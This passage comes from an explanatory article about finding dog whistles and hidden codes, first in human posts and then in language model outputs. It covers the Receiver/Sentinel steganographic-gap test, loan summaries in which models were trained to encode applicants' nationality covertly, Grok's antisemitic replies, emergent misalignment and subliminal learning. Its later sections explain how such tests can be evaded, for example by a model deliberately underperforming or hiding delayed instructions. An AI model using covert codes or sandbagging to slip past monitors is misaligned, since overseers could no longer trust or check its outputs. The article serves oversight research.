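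On Twitter, the direct version with a small Llama model found 82 of the 136 targets (60.29%). Its precision was 0.94%, so it made about 8,700 proposals, or roughly 106 for each correct one. Its F0.5 score is well below that of the filtered version that found two terms, but a team compiling a glossary would surely prefer the 82. At a minute per proposal, checking them all would take about 145 hours, which is tedious but feasible for a list that might be useful for a year. It would be unworkable for a monitor that had to repeat the work every day.

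The direct version's precision of 0.94% is about 35 times better than chance. Sasse and colleagues limited the vocabulary for their word vectors to 500,000 words, so picking from it at random would hit one of the 136 targets about once in 3,700 tries. They acknowledge that the glossary may have been in the models' training data, so it is uncertain how much of this result was discovery. The models they tested were small and are now old. A current model would probably interpret the posts better, but it is also more likely to have memorized the glossary.

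### What EarShot missed

None of the methods found the emoji codes, such as the "OK" hand sign or the glass of milk, both used by white supremacists. Sasse and colleagues attribute this to the way models split text into pieces, which handles emoji badly. The methods also missed phrases whose meaning depends heavily on context, including "Federal Reserve", "Willie Horton" and "Barack Hussein Obama". They did poorly on recent terms too, such as "jogger", which became a racist code in 2020 after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. EarShot found a few newer terms on Reddit, such as "genderist", but mostly returned old and well-known ones.

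That is partly a result of relying on repeated use. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes the life cycle of a dog whistle in terms of its sensitivity and specificity, which are roughly how reliably the in-group gets the message and how reliably everyone else misses it. A search that needs many examples will tend to find a term late in its life cycle, when outsiders may already be starting to understand it.

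On Gab, the filtered version returned mostly open slurs, while plain word vectors found less obvious terms such as "chosenites", an antisemitic name for Jews. The toxicity filter probably caused this. People use dog whistles partly to get past such filters, so a filter that keeps only hateful-looking posts discards the posts in which a dog whistle has worked. It keeps posts that combine a code with open abuse, and the keyword program picks out the abuse. It would be worth trying instead to keep polite posts that lie close to abusive ones.

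The benchmark also scores any term missing from the glossary as wrong, even if it is a real dog whistle. Sasse and colleagues read some of these terms and judged several to be new dog whistles. "Wakanda", the fictional African country in *Black Panther*, is a convincing example, since a user who wrote of hating "Wakandans" was plainly referring to Black people. "Brainwashing" is much less convincing. One of their two examples uses the word in its ordinary sense to complain about what public schools teach, and the other contains an open antisemitic slur, so its antisemitism isn't coded. Incomplete lists were also a problem for de Kock, who had the top 1,000 words from each of the two best methods labelled by hand before the main comparison.

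Some newer work looks for techniques of disguise instead of particular terms. Firoozfar and colleagues gave language models a catalogue of ways writers encode a meaning and readers recover it. On their 2,000 posts, the models did better with this catalogue than with four others or with none, though the size of the gain depended on the model. Such a catalogue can help with a new term if the writer made it in a familiar way. It is probably less useful for "inner city", because the words don't look altered. Detection of disguised words also still has plenty of room for improvement, since Wan and colleagues report that strong models often missed the codes in their restaurant reviews.

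### Right terms and right texts

FETCH measures precision over terms, which is the share of proposed terms that are codes. A monitor also needs precision over texts, which is the share of flagged texts that are coded and can be very different from precision over terms.

Suppose a search proposes ten terms and five are real codes. Four of these are rare inventions that appear in 50 posts each, always as codes. The fifth is "bankers", which appears in 10,000 posts, 200 of them coded. The five wrong terms appear in 1,000 posts each. Precision over terms is 50%, but a filter that flagged every post with a listed term would flag 15,200 posts, of which only 400, or 2.6%, were coded. Removing the five wrong terms would raise precision over terms to 100% but precision over texts to only 3.9%, because all the remaining false alarms come from "bankers", which is a real code.

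Replacing the word search with a detector that reads each text helps, but the base rate then matters a great deal. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of innocent texts that the detector flags, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is why the precision of the earlier detector, with 90% recall and 5% false alarms, fell from 95% on a balanced set to about 0.18% when one text in 10,000 was coded. By the same formula, for half of its alarms to be right when coded texts are that rare, the detector could flag only about one innocent text in 11,000, instead of one in 20. No detector tested on dog whistles so far has come close to that false-alarm rate.

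### What a second review must add

A second reviewer could check the alarms. Suppose the reviewer goes through that detector's 90 correct and 49,995 false alarms per million texts, and confirms 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. Precision rises from about 0.2% to 14%, so about six in seven confirmed alarms are still wrong.

Even this assumes that the reviewer doesn't share the detector's mistakes. If the first model misread a name because it resembles a slur, a second model reading the same sentence will probably make the same mistake. The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the detector didn't have, such as the writer's other posts, the replies, or personal knowledge of the community.

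The reviewer of a proposed term must also decide whether it has a second meaning, and for whom. Separately, the reviewer must estimate how often people use it that way, for example by reading 100 occurrences chosen at random. If only two of the 100 are coded, the term belongs in a glossary but not on a list of words to block.

### Wrongly accused

Wrongly flagging a post can amount to accusing its writer of bigotry. Sasse and colleagues warn that their system may flag minority communities more often than others, as hate speech detectors have done. One phrase in the glossary, "gibsmedat", mocks the speech of Black Americans through its spelling. A detector that learns to associate such spellings with bigotry could end up flagging Black Americans who write in that dialect.

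People also use codes to protect themselves. Gay people in a country that prosecutes them may avoid certain words for fear of the police, as extremists do for fear of moderators. Both groups would have a distinctive vocabulary that outsiders misread, so every method above would pick up both. Discovering a protective code could do more harm than a single false alarm, because it would give the police a list of coded words. De Kock and colleagues share their data and models only with verified researchers who sign an agreement, and mention unjust profiling and pre-emptive prosecution among the risks.

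Codes also depend on the country. Sasse and colleagues worked with American usage, and the glossary lists "public school", which in England means an expensive private school. A detector that knew the sarcastic French use of "Swedes" as a code would make a mistake if it applied that meaning to people from Stockholm.

Sasse and colleagues recommend that people check the output, and argue that with this safeguard the benefits outweigh the harms. That seems reasonable for a list of terms that experts have time to review, but less so for thousands of daily alarms about individual posts, particularly if the reviewers don't know the dialect and have a minute for each. A false alarm about a language model's output doesn't accuse anyone in the same way, but it can still give users worse service. If a user writes in a dialect and the model replies in it, a monitor may block the replies.

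### Searching a model's outputs

Most of these methods need seeds, a large number of writers and repeated use. The outputs of a language model supply some of this.

The glossary provides seeds for codes that a model might borrow from people, but there may be none for a private code. A tester could train a model to use a codeword and then search for the codeword's neighbours, but there is no particular reason to expect other codes among them. Comparing two bodies of text, as CantReader does, is more promising because it needs no seeds.

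The lack of separate writers is a bigger obstacle for de Kock's method, which contrasts groups of users and kept only words that more than 20 people had used. A model's output across a million conversations is more like the writing of one person. But a tester can contrast situations instead, for example by comparing what the model writes to a copy of itself with what it writes to people, or its outputs before and after a round of training. This could work better than comparing Flashback with Familjeliv, because the tester can keep the subject the same. A word that becomes common only when a copy is reading would deserve a closer look, though it might just be work jargon.

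A developer can easily collect repeated uses of a code if it is a stable word or phrase. A codeword that appears in one output in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in a million outputs. That is slightly fewer than the 122 uses of "globalist" that Boholm and colleagues had so much trouble with, but a developer can generate more outputs, while researchers can't add to Familjeliv's past posts. Models sometimes repeat odd words in their reasoning, and a search of this kind should find them.

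The search fails if no word has a consistent hidden meaning. In Alice's letters to Bob, "dreadful" may stand for a 1 in one sentence and a 0 in the next, so it has no second meaning for a word vector to capture. Two agents that agreed on a new codeword in every conversation would be almost as hard to detect, since each codeword would appear only a few times.

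## Measuring covert meaning by comparing two readers

A text with a covert meaning should affect two readers differently if only one of them can recover that meaning. A tester can give both readers the text and compare what they do, without decoding it. This could work even for Alice's letters to Bob, because Bob would go to the right gate at the right time and a prisoner without the key would not.

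Pollsters had noticed differences of this kind by 1988, when Richard Morin of the Washington Post wrote about a "Dog Whistle Effect", in which small changes to a question's wording sometimes greatly changed the answers. His explanation was that respondents "hear something in the question that researchers do not".

### A line from a hymn

In 2006 a political scientist tested a coded religious appeal on 402 Pentecostals, who watched a video of a fictional politician, Mike Reynolds. His speech came from George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union address, and its three versions differed only in the last sentence. One kept Bush's phrase "wonder-working power", which comes from the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood". Another made an openly religious appeal, and the third had no religious content. A second, religiously diverse sample of 783 people did the same experiment.

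The researcher also checked that the in-group knew the code. Five Pentecostal churches agreed to answer questions about hymns by phone, and all five knew this one. The main comparison was between Pentecostals who recognised the phrase and people in the general sample who didn't. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Last sentence of the speech | Pentecostals: impression of Reynolds | Pentecostals: likely to vote for him | Others: impression of Reynolds | Others: likely to vote for him |
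|---|---|---|---|---|
| No religious content | 3.47 | 3.27 | 3.66 | 3.35 |
| Phrase from the hymn | 3.94 | 3.51 | 3.61 | 3.21 |
| Openly religious | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.03 |

The phrase from the hymn improved the Pentecostals' impression by 0.47 points and hardly changed anyone else's (−0.05), which is what a dog whistle should do. The difference between the two groups is 0.52.

However, the openly religious version produced almost the same difference. It improved the Pentecostals' impression by 0.26 and worsened everyone else's by 0.22, a difference of 0.48. On voting, it divided the groups more than the hymn did (0.47 against 0.38). The general sample understood the open appeal, and those who dislike religious language in politics held it against Reynolds. So a difference in how two readers react is not enough to show that one of them missed something. The general sample's impression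 of Reynolds was about the same with the hymn as with no religious content, which is better evidence that they missed something in the hymn.

A more direct approach is to ask readers what they learned about the speaker. *White by Another Name?* did this in four experiments with 4,307 American Christians. After reading about bias against Christians, White Christians thought there was more bias against White people, but Black Christians did not. White Christians also judged a politician who worried about anti-Christian bias to be more willing to fight for White people. These questions measure what readers inferred, so they can show that a reader understood the message even if the reader hated it.

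### Readers with different attitudes

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which readers understand a code. The political scientists Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley divided readers by attitude instead. In a survey published in 2005, they asked white Americans whether they would rather spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on programmes against poverty. For half of the respondents, chosen at random, the question said "violent inner city criminals". In that half, respondents' views of African Americans predicted their answers much more strongly.

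This design can detect an effect that cancels out in the average. If "inner city" made prejudiced respondents ten points more likely to choose prisons and made an equal number of others ten points less likely, overall support for prisons wouldn't change. The design also fits Khoo's theory better than a test of who recognises a phrase does, because the two kinds of reader differ in their beliefs.

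Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer used a similar design to find out who responds to racial dog whistles. According to Brown University (2019), they first measured racial resentment in more than 800 white Americans, using statements such as one that blamed Black people's poverty on a lack of effort. About two weeks later, each person read one of three unattributed messages. The coded message was Ronald Reagan's complaint about welfare and "inner cities", the openly racist one came from the American Freedom Party, and the third was about global warming. The delay probably made the questions about race less likely to affect how people read the messages.

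As expected, the coded message strengthened the link between resentment and opposition to welfare, but mainly among liberals. Resentful white liberals turned against welfare most. Conservatives, who were less supportive of welfare to begin with, didn't change their views. In a second experiment, about gun control, the coded message also led resentful liberals to favour tighter restrictions.

Wetts suggested in TPM that conservatives may already have heard so much of this language in the news that one more message made no difference. If so, a reader might not react to a dog whistle either because he missed it or because he already agrees with it, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Wetts also reported that the liberals who responded to the coded message responded to the openly racist one too, even though participants overwhelmingly recognised it as offensive. This counts against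 the view that such appeals stop working once people notice them, but Wetts and Willer hadn't predicted the result, and Wetts said it needed further study.

### Information a reader can use

Language models are easier to test in this way than people. A tester can ask a model a question with a text and then ask it again without the text, and the model keeps no memory of the first attempt. The tester can also ask questions with a right answer, which avoids the problem of readers who understand a message but dislike it.

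The theory behind the test starts from a weakness in the usual definition of information. Claude Shannon's measure is roughly how much a text reduces uncertainty for a reader with unlimited ability. Encrypting a text may leave that amount unchanged, though most readers can no longer learn anything from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore measures information relative to a set of prediction methods, V, that the reader is able to use:

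I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

Here X is the text and Y is what the reader is trying to predict. H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the lowest average error any method in V can achieve without the text, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the lowest average error with it. The error for each prediction is −log of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer.

Suppose Alice's letter tells Bob which gate to use, north or south, and both are equally likely. Without the letter, the best prediction gives each gate a probability of ½, for an error of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). Bob decodes the letter and gives the right gate a probability of 1, so his error falls to 0 and the letter contains 1 bit of usable information for him. A reader without the key still gives each gate a probability of ½, so the letter contains no usable information for that reader.

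*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a text increases its usable information. Processing a text never increases its Shannon information, because Shannon's measure already assumes a reader who can do that processing. The two measures are the same if V, the set of methods available to the reader, includes every possible method.

### The Receiver and the Sentinel

Anwar and colleagues adapt this idea to language models by replacing the prediction error with any score the tester cares about, such as accuracy. Probabilities from different models are hard to compare, partly because models differ in style as well as in knowledge. The Receiver may know the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that does not. For each of them:

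gain = best score with the text − best score without it

The steganographic gap and its normalised form are then:

gap = Receiver's gain − Sentinel's gain

normalised gap = gap ÷ Receiver's gain = 1 − (Sentinel's gain ÷ Receiver's gain)

If the Receiver gains from the text, a normalised gap of 0 means that the Sentinel gains just as much, and 1 means that the Sentinel gains nothing. Each reader is allowed to ignore the text, so a confusing text can't produce a negative gain. (In practice, Anwar and colleagues use whichever is better of the scores with and without the text.)

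The gap depends on how useful a hidden message is to the Receiver, not on its length. A long hidden poem would produce no gap on a question about loans, but a single hidden bit could produce a large one if it revealed the loan decision. The measure therefore suits messages as small as a dog whistle.

The older statistical approach, which compares suspect texts with innocent ones, is a special case of comparing two readers. Suppose half of a batch of texts contain hidden messages and the task is to say which ones. The Receiver is always right, so it gains 0.5 over guessing. A Sentinel can gain at most half of the total variation distance, TV, which measures from 0 to 1 how different the two kinds of text are statistically. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − TV. If the disguise is perfect, TV is 0 and the gap is 1. A tester can also ask the readers which gate Alice meant, which doesn't require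 a sample of texts already known to be innocent.

### Heads, tails, suns and moons

The easiest example to follow is a task in which the model has to work out which side of a coin is up after as many as eight flips. The question gives the starting side and whether each flip landed on the same side as before or the other one. Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on this task. The first reasoned in plain language, the second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails.

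They then took the reasoning written by the four-word model and gave it to two readers, along with the original question. Both had to answer immediately, without any reasoning of their own, so they had to rely on the text. The four-word model, as Receiver, gained 0.52 in accuracy. The two-word model, as Sentinel, gained 0.37. The normalised gap is therefore:

1 − 0.37/0.52 ≈ 0.29

A reader who knew only half of the code could get about 71% of the benefit. The absolute difference is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points of accuracy.

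One of the published examples suggests how the Sentinel managed this. The reasoning passes through words such as "Sun", "Moon", "West" and "East". The last two flips leave the coin on the same side, written first as "West" and then as "Moon". A reader who knows "Moon" can give the answer without understanding "West". If the last word had been "West", the reader could still have worked it out from a nearby "Moon".

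The normalised gap rose to 0.92 when the plain-language model was the Sentinel. It was 0.70 when the same model was the Sentinel for the two-word model's reasoning. The Sentinel was missing two codewords both there and in the case with a gap of 0.29, but in the 0.70 case it had no familiar words to work from. Counting the words a reader doesn't know is therefore a poor substitute for testing the reader.

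The gain of 0.52 is slightly too large. The question has only two possible answers, so a sensible guesser gets at least 50% without the reasoning and can gain at most 0.50 from it. The Receiver must have scored 48% or less without the reasoning. Small errors like this can occur because the formula uses the best score a reader could get, while an experiment measures the score the reader got with a particular prompt.

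### A cipher, more time and a different question

In another test, Anwar and colleagues took ordinary reasoning about maths problems, exam questions and coin flips. They showed the Receiver the original and the Sentinel a version disguised with Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as they enciphered a larger share of the words. The experimenters had created the difference between the readers, so this was a test of the measure.

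Rot13 doesn't change digits, so the test worked on the maths problems only because every number had first been written out in words. When the digits were left alone and all the words were enciphered, most people would call the page unreadable, but the gap was at most 0.15 because the Sentinel could still pick out the answer from the numbers and equations.

The result also depended on the question the readers were asked. The team added a sentence to half of the texts indicating that the model knew it was being tested, such as one beginning "I am in evaluation mode". They then enciphered the words and left the digits alone. The gap stayed near zero when the readers had to solve the maths problem, but rose sharply when they had to say whether the text mentioned a test. Because a text can be covert for some purposes and not others, a tester has to ask about what the writer might be hiding.

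Anwar and colleagues also made the Sentinel reason for longer in the coin task with the two-word code, by repeatedly adding the word "Wait". As it reasoned longer, the gap shrank and the Sentinel more often worked out that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. A gap measured with a Sentinel that must answer at once may therefore be a poor estimate of the gap for a monitor that has several minutes.

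### When the Sentinel is weak or unwilling

The Sentinel is supposed to be as capable as the Receiver, except at reading the code. If it isn't, the result can be too high or too low.

With a smaller model as the Sentinel, the Rot13 test gave negative gaps when only a few words were enciphered. The small model was worse at solving the problems alone, so it had more to gain from reading someone else's reasoning. As an invented example, suppose a plain text raises the Receiver's accuracy from 60% to 90% and a weak Sentinel's from 20% to 70%. The gains are 30 and 50 points, and the normalised gap is −0.67. If part of the text is then put in code and the Sentinel reaches only 50%, its gain falls to 30 points, the same as the Receiver's, and the gap becomes 0. The test would miss the code even though the code lowered the Sentinel's accuracy by 20 points.

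A weak Sentinel can also cause a false alarm. Anwar and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a text is an honest but noisy clue to a yes-or-no question. A competent reader answers correctly 69% of the time, while a Sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time. This produces a gap of 19 points even though the text contains no code. They recommend comparing several Sentinels of different ability. If the gap remains with capable ones, a hidden code is a more likely explanation than a weak Sentinel.

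Even a capable Sentinel may refuse to help. In one experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaced each pair of letters with another pair. The reasoning explained how to write a program that would misbehave on one secret input, and the readers had to find that input. After 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as the Sentinel, 0.35 with GPT-5-mini and 1.00 with GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty reply, perhaps because its safety training discouraged it from dealing with scrambled text, so its score doesn't show that it couldn't understand the cipher. A tester who used only GPT-5 would have decided that the cipher was unbreakable, even though GPT-4.1 got most of the benefit from the reasoning.

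The ordinary GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage because it was closely related to the model that wrote the cipher. That makes it a good Sentinel for testing whether the cipher can be read at all, but a misleading one if the monitor will come from another company.

### The loan summaries again

Anwar and colleagues adapted a loan task from Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model summarizes an application and then decides on the loan from its summary. In Anwar's version, the correct answer was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. The honest rule, lending to people whose income exceeded their expenses, gave the correct answer only 70% of the time.

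Their model was less capable than the original one and didn't discover the trick for itself. They therefore trained it first to write positively about Welsh applicants and negatively about English ones, with a penalty for mentioning nationality. After further training on the loan task, its decisions were about 90% accurate. This model was the Receiver, and the same model before any of this training was the Sentinel. Both saw the application with the nationality removed, and then the summary:

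| Question | Receiver's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the applicant's nationality? | 44% | 46% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What is the loan decision? | 88% | 88% | 0.11 | about 0.22 | −1.00 |

Neither question gave a positive gap. On the loan decision, both readers could see that an unfavourable summary meant a rejection. The Sentinel gained more only because it started lower, at about 66% against the Receiver's 77%. (The −1.00 shouldn't be taken too literally, since dividing by a gain as small as 0.11 magnifies any error. A gain of 0.13 would have made it −0.69.)

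The result for nationality is stranger. Every English applicant in this dataset is rejected and every Welsh one accepted, so a reader who got 88% on the loan decision could have got 88% on nationality too, with one extra sentence explaining that rejected applicants are English. Neither model made the connection, including the one that wrote the summaries, which had learned to express nationality through their tone but had not learned to infer it from them.

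A gap of zero can mean that both readers understood the text or that neither did, so a tester should always look at the two gains separately. In this case, a third reader given the extra sentence would have had a large advantage over the Sentinel on the same summaries.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the slanted summaries are not steganographic, because they depend on associations that any capable model has. That seems right, but the applicants were still rejected for being English. The gap measures how well something in a text is hidden from the Sentinel, so a developer who relied on it alone would have approved a discriminatory system. The original monitor looked for mentions of nationality, and it might have detected the slant if someone had asked it to predict the decision.

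The slant can also develop into a more private code. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in the original experiment first used tone and then, after much longer training, switched to a code that did give it an advantage over an untrained reader. Their own training became unstable before reaching that stage. A test early in training could therefore find an open slant and miss the private code that later replaces it.

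### The same slant with another Sentinel

A second set of loan experiments produced a different result for a similar kind of slant. Anwar and colleagues trained models to use one of six codes for nationality. Some were purely visual, such as headings in capitals for English applicants and in lower case for Welsh ones. Another used "employment" for one group and "job" for the other. The Receivers, trained to read the codes, made the right decision every time. The Sentinel, which had learned to make loan decisions from ordinary summaries, was right 48% to 74% of the time, leaving gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points between it and the Receivers.

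One of the six codes was a slant, in which the summary presented a favoured applicant's education and job as signs of ability, and an unfavoured applicant's as signs of being overqualified or stuck. The Sentinel was right only 72% of the time, a gap of 28 points, even though a hostile summary again meant a rejection.

Most likely, this Sentinel had learned to judge applicants by their finances, which the code didn't change, so it paid little attention to unkind remarks about a master's degree. The untrained Sentinel in the earlier experiment hadn't learned to do this. The experiments also used different models, and the slant was probably narrower in the second, so they aren't cleanly comparable. But the result is still a good reason to specify the reader when calling a slant "open".

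A Sentinel's score can easily mislead, as it did with the code that used capital letters. The Sentinel at first scored only 48%, partly because the long, cautious summaries were unlike the short lists it had learned from. When the team had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, it scored 65%, and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35. The other 17 points had come from the unfamiliar writing rather than the code.

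### Covert to whom?

A language model can understand a dog whistle that a human reader misses. Kruk and colleagues gave crowdworkers and models 50 coded sentences, and the results allow a rough estimate of the normalised gap for each. Suppose the Receiver is an expert who can explain the coded term in all 50, and that nobody could guess any of the meanings without reading the sentences. The crowdworkers explained about 11, so the gap with them as the Sentinel would be 1 − 11/50 = 0.78. The gap would be 0.74 with GPT-4, which explained about 13 without seeing examples, and 0.28 with Gemini, which explained about 36 after seeing examples.

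The sentences are the same in all three cases, so none of these numbers is the true amount of covert meaning in them. Anwar and colleagues accept that their measure has no absolute value. They point out that the older approach has a similar problem, because its result depends on which innocent texts the tester chooses for comparison. They suggest that testers who want a fixed standard could make the Sentinel always a human reader, or a model that understands about as much as a person does.

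For most purposes, the Sentinel should be as similar as possible to the monitor that will be used in practice. If a company has a language model read every output, a phrase the model understands isn't covert for that company, even if the public wouldn't understand it. But if the model passes suspicious outputs to a human reviewer who doesn't know the code, the phrase is covert to the reviewer, who may clear it. A tester would need to measure the gap separately for the model and the reviewer.

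Using several Sentinels can also help identify the kind of code in a text. The gap for a public code should shrink quickly as the Sentinels become better informed. The gap for a private code may last longer, although "Sun" and "Moon" didn't take much thought to decode. If the writer and Receiver share a proper secret key, no amount of reading or thinking should help the Sentinel. In that case the gap can still show that the text helps the Receiver, but not what the text says.

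This also limits what dog whistles can contribute to the two-reader test. They help testers check that the gap shrinks when the Sentinel learns a code, because testers can easily find people and models with different amounts of knowledge. But testers can't use them to learn how the test would perform on a code that no available Sentinel could learn.

### When the test can't be used

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for the test. The tester must be able to capture the text and replay it to both readers, must be able to see what they do with it in a safe setting, and must be observing when the text takes effect.

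Written reasoning from a language model usually meets all three conditions. People are harder to test because someone who has heard a speech can't then respond as if they hadn't, so the political scientists compared groups instead. It is easy to replay a message to an agent that only answers questions, but if the agent would respond by moving money or deleting files, the tester has to build a convincing copy of its surroundings.

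Leaving something out of the copy can hide a code completely. Suppose Alice's letter tells Bob either "north gate if the flag is up, south if it is down" or the reverse, and the flag is equally likely to be up or down. In a test with no flag, Bob can decode the letter perfectly and still not know which gate to use. He does no better than the Sentinel, so the gap is zero. In the prison yard, he can see the flag, so he knows which gate to use. For a language model, the missing flag might be a web page that the agent will visit later, or some sign that it is no longer being tested.

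Delay causes a similar problem. If an agent saves an instruction and acts on it next month, a test that ends today will find nothing.

The tester also has to choose a question with a known answer. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, someone could hide a message that has no bearing on any of them. Missing such a message can be harmless. A company may put a hidden watermark in its model's text to identify where it came from, and a test about loan decisions doesn't need to detect it. But a tester who is worried about theft and asks only about loans will miss a message about theft. Adding questions can't make the coverage worse, so testers should use a range of them, based on the particular things a model might hide.

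Finally, the Receiver might realise what the test is for and deliberately answer badly when it has the text, which reduces its gain and closes the gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult because a Receiver that ignored its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious. It would have to do about as well as the Sentinel without knowing how well the Sentinel does. Testers can make this harder by keeping the Sentinel's identity secret or by using several Sentinels. This is a reasonable defence against today's models, but a model that could predict how an uninformed reader would answer each question could give those answers.

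## Checking model outputs for borrowed and self-made codes

A language model can borrow a code from the human writing in its training data, or training can leave it with a code that no person chose. Borrowed codes are easier to recognise, and one has already caused a public scandal.

### Grok and the surname

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, used an antisemitic catchphrase in public replies. According to PolitiFact, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok identified a person in a screenshot as Steinberg and, CBS News reported, added "that surname? Every damn time, as they say".

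"Every damn time" is an ordinary complaint, but as a reply to a Jewish surname it is an antisemitic meme. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok called it a nod to a "pattern-noticing meme" about people with such surnames in left-wing activism, which is much the same idea as "the noticing". Grok then named Hitler as the best person to deal with the supposed problem, which made the antisemitism explicit.

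X users noticed the replies first, or at least most visibly. Axios reported in *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) that several shared them, and that the Anti-Defamation League found Grok using terms common among antisemites and extremists. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had used the phrase hundreds of times. xAI froze the public account that evening, but Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* (2025) that people could still talk to Grok in a private tab. Other users couldn't have spotted a coded reply there.

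Engadget quotes xAI's explanation in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update late on July 7 had brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers removed instructions experimentally to find the cause and blamed three: not to worry about offending the politically correct, to reply like a human, and to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post Grok was answering. Grok therefore produced more hate in hateful threads, which would make it an amplifier in Saul's sense. The explanation may be incomplete, since Reichlin-Melnick said the behaviour wasn't new and blamed changes made a few days earlier.

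DogBench would not have caught Grok's use of "every damn time", because its prompts supply the coded term and Grok came up with the phrase itself. A word search would also have returned harmless uses of the phrase about printers. A better test is to run the same post many times with different surnames. If "every damn time" appears in 30 of 200 replies about a Steinberg and in none of 200 about a Sullivan, the surname is triggering the phrase. A developer can spot this problem without a glossary of coded terms, but only after thinking to vary the surname.

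### Numbers with a reputation

Numbers can be dog whistles too, since people who don't know the code see only ordinary numbers. White supremacists use 88 for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and 14 for a slogan of fourteen words.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Their main example was a model trained to write insecure code. In their "evil numbers" experiment, they trained a model on number lists written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. The lists included numbers associated with hate groups and crime. The researchers left the instructions out of the training data, but the trained model still gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions.

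Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, followed the same design with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the trained models 300 questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had both language models and people judge the answers:

| Training data | Unsafe answers according to model judges | Unsafe answers according to human judges |
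|---|---|---|
| Lists from a model told to be benevolent | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 lists from a model told to be evil | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 lists from a model told to be evil | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 lists from a model told to be evil | 33.7% | 38.0% |

The control model suggested selling unused belongings online. The model trained on 40,000 "evil" lists suggested an online scam.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial differences between datasets. An apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Dong and colleagues' control lists had the same format as the evil ones, so format alone probably doesn't explain their result.

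A model can also react to numbers with coded meanings without any training on them. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) put five numbers in a prompt as answers to "Think about a number" and then asked the model to choose 20 guests for a dinner party. When the numbers were extremist codes such as 88 and 1488, Claude Sonnet 4.6 occasionally chose only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards darker guests but never chose only Nazi leaders, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't change its list.

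Three models from one company are not much evidence for Abram's conclusion that more capable models are more susceptible because they have richer cultural associations, and the strongest of the three reacted less than the middle one. Lucky numbers also made Sonnet's guests somewhat darker, so extremist codes did not cause all of the shift, although the all-Nazi guest lists are harder to explain without them.

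### Traits that pass through innocent numbers

The obvious precaution is to remove 88, 666 and the like from the training data. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this isn't enough. They called the effect subliminal learning, and the usual experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a trait, often just by telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
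3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on those lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "owl" much more often than before.

Misaligned behaviour passed to students in the same way, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used number lists that excluded 13 loaded numbers, including 88, 666 and 911, and students still learned to answer in German when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Skills can also pass to students. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.

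Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but did not find it between independently trained ones. Their theory is that if two models start with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs pushes its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever those outputs are about.

Later work has weakened the condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested thousands of pairs of small models that differed in specific ways. They counted a student as a clear case if its preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

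| Teacher and student | Clear cases | Median gain among clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

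The effect is far stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but a shared base isn't required. A developer who used a different model as the student would remove most of the risk in this setting. This protects less when the teacher writes ordinary prose, because other researchers have used such prose to pass preferences between unrelated models.

Researchers also disagree about whether the training method matters. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. But Tang and colleagues also transferred a preference when training all of a small model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

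### Why a list of codes can't catch it

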